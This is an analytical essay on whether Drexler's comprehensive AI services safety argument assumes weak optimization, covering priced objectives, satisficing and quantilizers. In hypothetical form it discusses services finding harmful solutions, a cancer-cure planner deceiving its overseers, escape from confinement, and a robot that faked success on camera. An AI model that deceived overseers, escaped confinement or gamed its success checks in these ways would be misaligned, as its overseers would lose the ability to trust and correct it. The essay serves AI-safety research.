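# Does the safety case for comprehensive AI services assume that each service optimizes only weakly?

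## What an AI service is and what can be limited about it

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence could develop and what form it could take. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the model at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and circulated drafts from late 2016. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of systems that each do some job for a client, such as translating a text, steering a car, designing a part, or criticizing another system's design. One of the jobs is building new services. A collection that can build a service for each new task can eventually handle any task, so the collection has general intelligence even if no single system in it does.

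Drexler was arguing against an older picture of advanced AI. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined what might go wrong with one. This literature usually describes a single agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in the world to reach a goal. The agent's goal is open-ended, so its work is never finished, and it improves itself along the way. Drexler replies that people can get the benefits of such a machine without building one. AI research consists of technical tasks that people can automate piece by piece, and each gain speeds up the next round of research without any one system rewriting itself.

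Drexler's report has a chapter on the risks of services, including that people will use them to do damage or to build the very agents he would rather avoid. His safety claim is only that a service can be far better than any human at its task and still have no use for power, survival or extra resources.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Drexler still holds this view. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows.

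### The definition

Drexler writes that services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Based on this, Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does some task with limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. One run of a service is an episode, and nothing that happens after the episode ends counts towards the service's objective.

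The standard example of an AI service is translation. The system takes text in one language and produces text in another, which completes the task. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well requires a good deal of knowledge about human motives, so a superhuman translation service might contain more knowledge of the world than any person has. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) points out that such a system is still a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. People run it again and again, and he would not call it an agent.

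Many services are agents. A self-driving car that takes one passenger to one address has to plan and act, and it fits the definition. Shah also counts agents that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a numerical score), provided that they work in episodes. In the 2018 talk, Drexler even includes military tactics. The definition excludes open-ended goals but allows planning, broad knowledge and great skill, so a reader who takes "service" to mean something passive or weak will misread the argument.

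### Why a bounded job looks safer

The worry about agents with open-ended goals rests largely on instrumental subgoals, which help achieve almost any other goal. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent cannot finish a long project if somebody switches it off, so it has reason to stay switched on whatever the project is. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could give a machine reason to convert every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware.

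Chess is about as narrow as a task gets, so Minsky's example is a warning that narrowness alone gives no protection. In Drexler's argument, the protection comes mostly from limits on time. A chess program with one computer and two minutes for its move gains nothing from seeking new hardware, which would take far longer than two minutes to build and could not improve the score after the move. Instrumental subgoals bring benefits only later, so effort spent on them is wasted if the objective stops counting when the episode ends, however intelligent the system is. Google's translation system of the time had no goal beyond the sentence it was translating, and on Drexler's account more intelligence would not have given it one.

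A service may run millions of times, but by definition each episode is scored alone, so the service gets no credit in one episode for creating an advantage in the next. The definition does not guarantee that training will produce systems that fit it, but *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) gives some reason to expect this: training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

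The argument also covers only individual services. Drexler expects the companies and other organizations that use services to keep pursuing money, technology and influence as they do now, and the economy as a whole to tend in the same direction.

Shah notes an exception. A subgoal can still arise if it helps with the task before the time limit. For example, a service with an hour to run and an internet connection might benefit from getting more computing power within that hour. Ending the episode removes the service's reasons to prepare for what comes after, but it doesn't limit what the service might do during the episode to get a better score. How many ways of doing so the service finds depends on how hard it searches.

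### Four limits

The word "bounded" has several meanings, which a service that plans a delivery round can illustrate. A van leaves a depot, visits ten addresses and finishes at the last one. The service receives a table of driving times between all the places and returns an order of stops. An order with a shorter total time scores better.

The task bound limits what the objective covers in space, time and scope, which here is one van, ten addresses and today's round. The episode lasts one second, after which the service returns its list and the run ends. The resource bound limits what the service may use in that second, say 25,000 additions and enough memory for a few thousand numbers. The last thing that can be limited is search intensity, which is how strongly the service selects among possible solutions. Much of the literature calls this optimization power.

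Ten stops allow 3,628,800 different orders. One version of the service tries orders at random and keeps the best. Adding up the ten legs of a route takes nine additions, so the budget is enough to try about 2,800 orders. Another version uses dynamic programming, a textbook method that works out the quickest way to cover each small group of stops, stores the answers and builds longer routes from them. For ten stops this takes 23,040 additions and finds the quickest order of all. The two versions have the same task, the same one second to run and the same budget, and differ only in search intensity.

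Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the difference. Rank all the options by the objective, find the share that is at least as good as the option chosen, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

bits of selection = −log₂ (options at least as good as the chosen one ÷ all options)

Choosing the best of 1,024 options counts as 10 bits, because the share of options at least that good is 1/1,024, and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) uses a smaller case, the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter, or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share. The random planner typically reaches about 11 bits and the exact planner nearly 22, so the exact planner's share is about 1,300 times smaller.

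The number of bits depends on which options one counts, and Yudkowsky concedes that for most real problems nobody can calculate it exactly. One reader complained under the post that the formula leaves out how many attempts a search took. For AI services this omission is useful, because it keeps the measure of a result separate from the budget used to reach it. In the two planners, a fixed budget did not determine the number of bits.

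Drexler's recent writing proposes limits on some of these quantities but not on others, including search intensity. In *The Resource Frame* he wants the systems that carry out tasks to work within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", where authority means what a system has permission to do. He adds that a smarter system is better in every role.

### What a harder search might find

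Harder search is a safety problem only if there is something harmful to find. The usual reason to expect this is that a system optimizes a proxy objective, a measurable score used in place of what people want, and the two can differ. The route planner's proxy is the total number of minutes in its table, but the dispatcher wants the parcels to arrive and the driver to obey the law, neither of which is in the table. Drexler gives the more serious example of social media algorithms that maximize engagement. In his account, they produce addiction and polarization while doing exactly what people selected them to do. This example shows how far a proxy can diverge from what people want, but it is weak evidence about services, because those algorithms run continuously on enormous audiences and are not confined to a short episode.

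Suppose the driving-time table contains an error that makes 36 of the 3.6 million orders, about one in 100,000, look faster than all the others. Each of those 36 sends the van down a street that the city has closed for schoolchildren. The random planner returns one of them in roughly 3 runs out of 100, while the exact planner returns one every time.

The random planner is mostly safe, but only because it searches badly. The weak-search premise is that services in general do not search hard enough within their tasks to find the harmful solutions. The task bound and the length of the episode do not distinguish the two planners, because the bad routes lie inside the task and pay off before the episode ends.

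### Search done before the episode starts

Both planners select an order while they perform the service, which is run-time search. Training-time search is selection done earlier, while someone is building the service. A third planner could be a neural network that a company has trained for months on millions of old delivery rounds. Given ten addresses, it might produce an excellent order almost at once, without comparing alternatives. If that order ranks third or fourth out of 3.6 million, the planner still scores about 20 bits, because the formula depends only on the order it produces.

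Real systems often mix the two. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did the work of building it once, but the machine had to search again in every game.

Drexler relies heavily on the separation between building a system and running it. A released AI system can be software that no longer learns, which lets developers test it at length before anyone depends on it. They can also use far more data, computation and time to build it than a single run would need. A limit on the resources for a run therefore restricts only the search done during that run. Drexler treats development as another bounded task with its own limits, but those limits can be high, so a service that runs for one second with few resources may use the results of a very large search done during development.

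Shah has a different reservation about the separation. The reinforcement-learning agents that worry people typically learn or plan while running, and a trained system with an external memory might do its own planning even after its developers have switched off the training algorithm. It could then do more run-time search than its design suggests.

This raises two questions. The first is whether the argument for the safety of services needs the weak-search premise, or whether the task bound and the end of the episode are enough however hard a service searches. Drexler holds that strong optimization can make a service safer. If the argument does need the premise, the second question is whether resource bounds make it true. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since a better route-planning method got twice as many bits out of the same 25,000 additions, and methods keep improving.

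## What Drexler's report and its critics say about strong optimization

In section 8 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that stronger optimization makes a service safer if its developers have set up the objective properly, so he does not assume that services optimize weakly. In an email that Shah published with Drexler's permission, Drexler wrote that many people had fallen into the habit of seeing flexible optimization as the problem, when it usually puts a strong constraint on what a system does. He called such flexibility "simply useful" for bounded tasks, no matter how far ahead the system plans or how much it has to know.

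It is harder to say whether Drexler's argument works without the weak-search premise. That depends on a condition about costs that he sometimes leaves out.

### The race car and the bus

Drexler argues that optimizing something for one job makes it worse at others. He compares a competitive race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers, with a bus, which will never set a land speed record. He likewise expects that efficient systems for translation and vehicle route planning will never be able to do each other's jobs. Abilities that don't help with a task take up memory, computation and training time, so developers who optimize hard and take this resource use into account will end up with a system that lacks those abilities.

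Drexler returns to this idea in section 9.4, where he adds that a service that wastes time and computing power will lose out to a competitor that doesn't. In section 11.6 he writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In section 19 he says that optimization can remove both the wasteful pursuit of instrumental subgoals and the modeling and planning that would lead to it.

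This rests on Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. In section 6.6, Drexler points out that such a machine could equally well have a small goal.

The vehicle analogy fits hardware better than software. A car has one body, and every seat adds weight, but two skills in a neural network can share most of their parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). In an example from the report, Google used the design of its translation system to train a single model on 12 language pairs. Drexler says the model had 278 million parameters, no more than a model for one pair, and came reasonably close to the quality of the best single-pair models. Pressure to save resources would still favor a single-pair model here, but only slightly. And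 since good translation draws on wide knowledge of the world, optimizing a translator harder can make its knowledge broader.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument of section 8 goes roughly like this:

1. The objective covers a limited stretch of space, time and scope, and nothing outside it earns any score.
2. The objective subtracts a cost for the resources the service uses, including computation.
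3. The objective subtracts a cost for unintended effects that matter to people.
4. Stronger optimization brings a system closer to the best possible score.
5. Off-task abilities and plans use resources and earn nothing, and harmful side effects lose points, so a system near the best score has little of either.
6. Stronger optimization therefore makes a service safer.

An objective with both kinds of cost is a priced objective. Drexler gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits his description is

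score = task value − a × resources used − b × unintended effects

where a and b are weights that the developers choose. He is clear about what the costs add. If an objective is merely bounded, distant effects earn nothing, so the service has no reason to aim at them, though it may still cause them along the way. Once they carry a cost, optimization works against them. Drexler compares this with work by Armstrong and Levinstein on "reduced-impact" AI, meaning systems that have as little effect on the world as their task allows.

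In the earlier delivery example, an error in the table of driving times led the exact planner to pick orders that use a closed street. Suppose these orders look five minutes faster than the best legal order, and the developers add ten minutes to the score of any order that uses a closed street. The bad orders then score five minutes worse than the best legal one, so the exact planner never picks them.

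The planner that tries orders at random does worse under the new objective. Its sample occasionally contains a bad order, and the planner can still choose it if every legal order in the sample is more than five minutes slower than the best legal order. In this case the stronger search is safer, as Drexler says.

But the result depends on the size of the penalty. If the developers add only three minutes, the bad orders still score two minutes better and the exact planner picks them again. If the planner has no data on which streets are closed, it can't apply the penalty at all. Penalizing computation would not help either, because adding up a bad order takes exactly as many additions as adding up a good one.

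Drexler's argument needs the weak-search premise only when some harmful solution carries no penalty or too small a one. If every harmful solution carries a penalty larger than its gain, a service is safe however hard it searches. Otherwise, it is safe only as long as it fails to find a harmful solution that is worth more than its penalty. In section 11.6, Drexler omits the condition that the penalties be large enough and writes that for any bounded task, stronger optimization means stronger constraints. Without the penalties that is false, as the exact planner's first route shows.

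### What the prices leave out

Drexler calls the bounds and the costs "natural conditions for AI services". This is plausible for resources, since somebody has to pay for the computing. It is less plausible for unintended effects, because a company often doesn't pay for harm to other people.

Section 14 of Drexler's report mentions AI systems that make games more addictive and messages more appealing whether or not they are true. The report also describes XiaoIce, a chatbot that its developers trained very successfully to form supportive emotional relationships and keep conversations going as long as possible. Drexler also imagines a learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Drexler presents these cases as dangers, so they don't contradict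 him, but they make it hard to believe that objectives will automatically include a penalty for side effects.

Drexler's main proposal here is a predictive model of human approval, which developers would train on large collections of human opinions. Section 26 gives the example of an engineering service that generates designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. Drexler admits that such a service fits the classic picture of a dangerous AI, since it models the world, makes plans and talks to people. He wants developers to use models of disapproval to reject any design with predictable and serious side effects. The difficulty is with side effects that nobody predicted, which a search through a very large number of designs is likely to produce. A model of approval is also a proxy objective, and developers will need experiments to find out how far they can optimize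 against it before it fails.

In Section 9.4, Drexler concedes that a system trained to serve other systems might carry out tasks nobody knows about, but says they will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This still allows unknown tasks that use few resources or improve the system's score, and driving down the closed street did both.

Section 25 has a cleverer solution for one kind of harm. An advisory system that developers reward for results has a reason to manipulate its clients, because advice achieves nothing unless somebody follows it. Its expected score is

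probability that the client accepts × value of the result if the client accepts

Advice worth 10 points if accepted has an expected score of 5 when half of all clients would accept it. If the system exaggerates the benefits and nine clients in ten accept, the expected score rises to 9. Drexler proposes to score only the value of the result given that the client accepts. The honest and exaggerated versions then both score 10, so the system gains nothing by manipulating clients, however intelligent it is.

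This is the report's best example of safety that does not depend on weak search. But if developers measure results only among the clients who accepted, an adviser could raise its average by scaring off clients with difficult problems. Drexler also notes that the change does not prevent advice that fulfills a request in a perverse way. That risk depends on how well the system assesses its options. He also expects competition to favor advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

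### Ngo's version of the model

Some readers understood the model differently. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed it with Drexler several times, wrote a 2019 summary and received Drexler's comments on a draft. Ngo says that no entity will be "optimising extremely hard" towards its goals in the way that most safety researchers fear. One of his reasons is that each service will be specialized and myopic, meaning that it attends only to its performance in the current episode.

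The reason Ngo gives concerns what a service optimizes and for how long, but a reader who starts from this summary could easily conclude that weak search is part of the model. The exact route planner is about as specialized and myopic as software can be, and it still finds the best of 3.6 million orders. Ngo agrees with Drexler if he means only that no service will pursue an open-ended goal. If he means that services will search weakly, specialization and myopia don't support the claim.

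### Who does the optimizing

Most of section 8 of Drexler's report is about optimization applied to a system from outside, as when engineers optimize a race car that itself optimizes nothing. Drexler writes about "external" optimization that limits a system's "internal" capabilities, and his diagram shows pressures during development. He also describes optimizing a service as a bounded task for another service. Shah was worried instead about a system that learns or plans while it is running.

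In section 7, Drexler describes agents trained to be curious and to plan with an internal model of the world, and says that their search can find unexpected solutions. In section 8.5, he argues that developers can limit a system's search through their own optimization of the system. Devising a perverse plan takes computation and information, so developers who penalize the use of these heavily enough will get a system without the means to devise one.

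This brings back something close to the weak-search premise. The service searches hard on its task and hardly at all elsewhere. Drexler presents this as a result of optimization, whereas the premise assumes it. Penalizing computation should remove planning that has nothing to do with the task, but it leaves any planning that raises the score by more than the penalty, including Shah's exception about subgoals that help before the time limit.

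Developers could set the weight on computation above its actual cost. Drexler says that the two need not match and that developers can choose the weight to shape the system. But a service that has to plan less than its owner's budget allows will probably do worse work, and a rival with a lower weight will take its customers. Competition would then weaken the constraint, although Drexler expects it to strengthen the constraint in section 9.4.

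After more emails with Drexler, Shah thought it reasonable to expect systems specialized for bounded tasks that don't run broad searches for long-term plans. He was still worried about inner optimizers, which are trained systems that have learned to search for ways to achieve goals of their own, and he did not know what Drexler thought about them. In Section 8, Drexler shows that developers have a reason to want a system without off-task planning, but he leaves open whether a given training run will produce one.

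### A bounded plan to cure cancer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, tested the model with a hypothetical planning service in the comments under Shah's summary. If someone asked the service for a plan to cure cancer, he wrote, why would being bounded stop it from proposing a plan that kills everyone and deceives the people who might prevent this? A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai imagined a developer in a hurry who had removed human review and sent the plans straight to a machine that carries them out.

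Shah admitted that he had said the wrong thing earlier. The dangerous subgoals would still exist, he wrote, but "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this was easier to deal with because people can read a plan, and they can ask for one based on a pragmatic reading of the request instead of a literal one. He said he couldn't fully explain why he found the difference important.

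The case shows a gap in the argument from time limits. The planning service may run for a minute, use a fixed amount of computation and receive no reward for anything that happens afterwards, yet its output can describe ten years of action. If the objective rewards the number of cancers cured according to the service's own forecast, it covers those ten years even though the episode ends after a minute. Drexler would say that this objective isn't bounded in time or scope, and by premise 1 he would be right. But then a short run isn't enough to make a service bounded, and someone also has to check what the score refers to.

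Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought "cure cancer" was too broad a goal for Drexler to consider safe. Drexler discusses this example in section 28, citing a paper by Nate Soares in which a system given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He answers that nobody would sensibly treat cancer research as one task. It consists of many, such as developing techniques, modeling cells, judging proposals and running clinical trials. Physicians, regulators and legislators oversee this work. His answer limits the scope of the task but not how intensively a system searches for solutions.

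McCluskey then reread the report and partly changed his mind. He now thought that senior decision makers would have a service that could produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and that they would probably restrict access to it. He suspected Drexler of being deliberately vague about its safeguards. It also mattered that responsible organizations develop such a service first, which he called one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Shah replied that his definition of a service included plan makers, so his claims about services had to apply to them too.

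The report gives some support to both views. In section 27, Drexler argues that people will keep control of strategic decisions because these are rarely urgent. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He makes an exception for fast tactical work such as missile defense and financial trading, where competition favors letting the AI system act directly. Nobody has time to read the plan in those jobs, so safety depends on the system's objective or its search.

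### Whether a hard search finds strange plans

Shah wrote that a planning process that considers odd ideas, such as breaking out of its confinement, will typically find nothing useful, and that training will replace it with something that helps with the task. Donald Hobson disagreed. He thought that the confinement would have many flaws and be easy to escape, and that the deeper problem was that people don't know how to recognize those flaws.

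Shah answered that a system would have to try breaking out several times before it became good at it. The first clumsy attempt would not help with the task, so training would discourage the behavior before it could improve. Hobson replied that a system which gets stuck so easily would not be very intelligent or useful. He argued that people can sense roughly where a good plan might lie, work it out and carry it out successfully on the first attempt. He also mentioned AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which could play perfect chess the first time after hearing the rules.

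Shah conceded the point about AIXI but said that nobody knew how to build anything like it. Hobson accepted that training by small improvements probably can't reach most of the really dangerous escapes, but he did not want to have to rely on this. He had noticed that the defense assumed weak search. Shah's claim was that systems which learn by small steps would not reach a good escape plan, rather than that such plans would score badly.

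In his other reply, Shah said that a collection of services would probably notice such a plan but would not carry it out, because some service would have the job of preventing things that people don't want. This defense allows strong search and relies on one system to check another. It is closer to the approach of Drexler, who wants separate services to criticize each other's proposals.

The commenter ESRogs brought up AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. ESRogs thought that with continued training it could become far better than any human at Go without ever trying to break into the physical world for more computing power. ESRogs added that, with enough computation, it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashes the program, but this would probably happen long before it found a way out of its virtual machine, and either might take too much computation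 to matter.

AlphaZero is good but limited evidence for Drexler. Its search is very strong and it is harmless, so strong search alone does not make a system dangerous. In Go, though, the rules fully define winning, and the program can only place a stone. An engineering or advisory service has many more possible actions and an objective that leaves things out. Even for Go, the last part of ESRogs's answer relies on the search staying below some threshold. Another commenter made a similar point about Google Maps, which plans around obstacles while running, but only those on its map. These programs are safe mostly because they can consider only a few kinds of things.

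ESRogs then asked how much less bounded a task can become before a system loses its focus on it. Nobody in the discussion had an answer. Theorists have approached the question through examples such as a broomstick whose only job is to fill a cauldron, and an episodic agent that its designers seal inside a box.

### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's main objection is that it is harder to make sure services are safe when they are more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

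Drexler would reject the first half of Ngo's sentence, at least for a service with a priced objective, because more power makes such a service safer. Where the prices are incomplete, Ngo is right, and the second half of his sentence shows the drawback of falling back on weak search. People could keep each service weak enough to miss the harmful solutions, but it would also miss many good ones, just as the random route planner rarely found either the closed street or a fast route. Developers under competitive pressure are unlikely to accept such weak services for long, and Drexler doesn't ask them to.

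Ngo was most concerned about the service that oversees the others and divides up large projects. It would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and episodes long enough to carry out a complicated plan. The end of the episode then gives much less protection, because subgoals such as acquiring resources have time to become useful. Shah replied that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and that people could monitor which services it used for each task. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous.

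The dispute here is about what is lost when a task is split among separate services. Ngo gave the example of writing his own summary, which required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. He did not see how several separate services could share that impression. Shah expected systems made of separate parts to come first and integrated ones to replace them gradually, once there was enough computation and data. He thought the history of deep learning supported this, since systems trained as a whole had repeatedly outperformed systems people assembled from parts.

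### What Drexler changed after general-purpose models arrived

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. Since then developers have mostly built services by training one general model on huge amounts of text and then adapting it to particular jobs. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a route, so it still has the off-task abilities that cost pressure was supposed to remove.

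In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He also explains why specialist models did not win, though computing costs alone favored them. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more text. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. But a specialist model needs experts to choose the field, prepare the data and check the results, and such experts seldom work at AI companies. The companies could get capital more easily than time, knowledge and coordination, so they built general models.

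This is a serious problem for premise 5. Developers did economize, but mainly on human effort, which they saved by teaching one model everything at once. The cost of computation leads to narrow systems only if it outweighs the other costs. *Orchestrating Intelligence* forecasts that AI assistance will soon make specialists easy to build and that large general models will coordinate them. That may happen, and it would restore some of the pressure that section 8 relies on.

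Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He kept the claim that strong optimization can make services safer and repeated the conditions about bounds and costs. He added that language models face pressure to become smaller and cheaper, but that more capable models also attract more demand, so more copies run, use more resources in total, and have more unintended effects. The total effect on the world can therefore grow even as each episode uses fewer resources.

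Drexler also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that his argument that they would be more complicated than services had lost much, though not all, of its force. He noted, in discussing instrumental subgoals, that language models show intelligence without having goals of their own, yet readily play the role of systems that pursue bounded goals or propose plans to conquer the world, depending on the prompt. Training and instructions for a particular job keep them on task in a way he called "flawed, but bounded".

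General models also change the argument between Shah and Hobson. Shah assumed that a service would have to practice escaping within its own task, where training would discourage it. But a model trained on a great deal of text about computer security and human psychology starts the task with much of the knowledge it would need. Most of the search took place during that earlier training, and nobody had to aim it at escaping.

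Newer language models support Drexler on one point. In 2019 the model of human approval was a proposal, and by 2023 he could say that it existed, since language models predict fairly well what people will object to. A service can use such a model to check whether a plan is acceptable. Drexler also remarked that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so it would be useful for a system to consult the law. Unintended effects are therefore easier to penalize than when he wrote section 8, at least those that a reader of the plan would recognize.

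Drexler's recent writing puts more emphasis on controls outside the service. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a January 2025 post in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, is about how people can use systems smarter than themselves without trusting them. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he suggests filtering a coordinating model's training data so that it knows less, and giving it selective access to outside resources for the knowledge it lacks. People could also monitor how it coordinates the specialists. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a November 2025 post that Keith Henson (2025) forwarded to a mailing list, traces common intuitions about intelligence to biological evolution. The limits on authority and resources that Drexler proposed in 2026 are part of the same approach.

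Drexler still doesn't ask for services that search less. In 2019 he argued that a service would be safe partly because it lacked the abilities to do anything but its task. He now relies on other systems and people to control how a service uses its abilities. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that, under this arrangement, a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could still direct enormous AI resources. One model's limits may therefore be a poor guide to how much search other systems do under its direction.

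## Theory: what a strong optimizer does with a bounded goal

### The broomstick and the cauldron

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it carries water until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the scene to argue that a job can look small and still have no natural stopping point. In his talk MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a robot gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, adds a deadline of 1 pm and counts the cauldron as full at 90%:

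U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm
U = 0 otherwise

This goal looks fully bounded because it concerns only one cauldron, nothing after 1 pm counts, and no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron.

The trouble comes from uncertainty. A maximizer ranks its possible plans by expected utility, which here is

E[U] = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

where P is the broomstick's own estimate of the probability. That estimate never reaches exactly 1, because the camera that shows a full cauldron could be faulty, or the memory of having filled it could be corrupt. Statisticians call this Cromwell's rule: nobody should give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. Another bucket therefore always helps a little. There is an endless series of plans, each taking more effort than the one before and each scoring slightly higher, and the broomstick goes as far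 along the series as it can.

Suppose that filling the cauldron once leaves a 1% chance that it isn't full, and that each extra precaution halves that chance. After ten precautions the chance is about one in 100,000, and after twenty it is about one in 100 million. The twentieth precaution is almost worthless to Mickey, but the maximizer still takes it because the objective has no penalty for doing so.

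A penalty on effort changes this. If each precaution loses the broomstick 0.001 points, the first three are worth taking, because they raise the probability by 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125. The fourth would add only 0.000625, so the broomstick stops. Drexler's priced objective works here as he hopes, since the broomstick optimizes as hard as before and the floor stays dry. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort. If Mickey penalizes only the use of buckets, the broomstick can still build a second broomstick to guard the cauldron.

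A fixed supply of water would also prevent the flood, and Drexler's definition of a service includes a limit on resources. But the limit has to hold even though the system would gain from getting around it, since extra water would raise its score before 1 pm.

The Arbital entry also warns that even if a system's overall goal is bounded, the goal of some component may not be. For example, a routine might try to improve the system's use of memory as far as possible. If a service is made of many parts, somebody therefore has to check the components as well as the overall goal.

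### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Instead of pricing effort, Mickey could tell the broomstick to stop looking for the best plan. Under a satisficing rule, any plan is acceptable if it reaches a threshold, for example

E[U] ≥ 0.95

The broomstick can now find a plan that is fairly sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and do nothing more. The rule treats all plans above 0.95 as equally acceptable, so there is no longer an endless series of better plans.

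The rule's weakness is that it also permits flooding the workshop, which fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95. Which plan the broomstick carries out depends on how it happens to search for one, and the rule doesn't specify that.

We can calculate the difference for the delivery planners from the first section. Suppose the dispatcher accepts any order of stops that takes less than a certain time, and that 1% of the 3.6 million orders qualify, or about 36,000, including the 36 that use the closed street. A planner that tries orders at random and returns the first acceptable one will use the closed street about once in 1,000 runs. The exact planner finds the fastest order, checks that it is acceptable and returns it. That order meets the time limit but uses the closed street, so the exact planner returns a bad order every time.

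A threshold also doesn't help when the system can pass the test in the wrong way. In a comment under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a researcher retells a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to do something it would recognize as success. The robot held the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. As the commenter remembers it, the team fixed this by also giving the robot its joint positions.

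Systems that can change themselves or build other systems pose a further problem. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a satisficer may find it acceptable to replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably fill the cauldron. Satisficing is therefore consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that the agent approves of its present way of choosing but also approves of others. The same choice arises at many points in ordinary software, because whenever a program has a list of good candidates, taking the top one is as easy as taking any other.

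### Mild optimization and low impact

People who ask for a satisficer usually want something stricter, a system that finds a good enough solution and doesn't push on towards an extreme one. Arbital calls this mild optimization. In its example, a machine asked to paint one car pink should paint the car and stop, without working on tiny improvements to its score.

Mild optimization is different from low impact, which means changing as little of the world as the job allows. A low-impact system can still optimize very hard, for instance by trying to reduce its side effects to exactly zero. If its measure of side effects has a flaw, a hard enough search is likely to find it. The possibilities in Arbital's list of open problems include a machine that freezes everything within reach so that nothing changes, and one that edits people's brains so that they don't notice their cars are a different color.

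Drexler's penalty for unintended effects is a low-impact measure, and if the measure is flawed, a mild optimizer is less likely to exploit the flaw. Arbital recommends combining a small goal, an impact penalty and mildness, because each part should be as safe as possible on its own in case another fails. I think this is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't support relying on weak search alone, since the same entry warns against planning to use the fallback.

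### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise form of mildness, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. She called the system a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives a probability to every possible action. It might be how likely a person doing the job would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
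3. Keep the highest-ranking actions that together make up a share q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base distribution could produce.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm. Suppose each action has some hidden cost that the utility function leaves out, and that no cost is negative. Then

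expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The proof is short, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out its main step. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have base probabilities adding up to q. To make them add up to 1, it divides each by q, and every other action gets probability 0. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

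Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's limit.

If q = 0.01 and the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, as all the closed-street orders do for the delivery planner. These orders make up about one in 100,000 of all orders, so a 0.01-quantilizer that starts from random orders picks one about once in 1,000 runs.

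A quantilizer limits how intensely a system searches. The limit doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. It also doesn't depend on how well the system ranks actions, which is unusual among safety proposals. Keeping the top 1% of actions guarantees about 6.6 bits of selection (log₂ 100), and each further bit doubles the possible harm. A quantilizer therefore makes weak search a rule for building services rather than an assumption about them.

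A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why some selection helps and too much hurts. A system can give three outputs. Two are common, with base probabilities of 49% each, and people would rate them 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true rating of only 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a maximizer always picks the rare, bad output. Applying Taylor's procedure to these numbers gives:

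| q | Chance of the bad output | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.65 |
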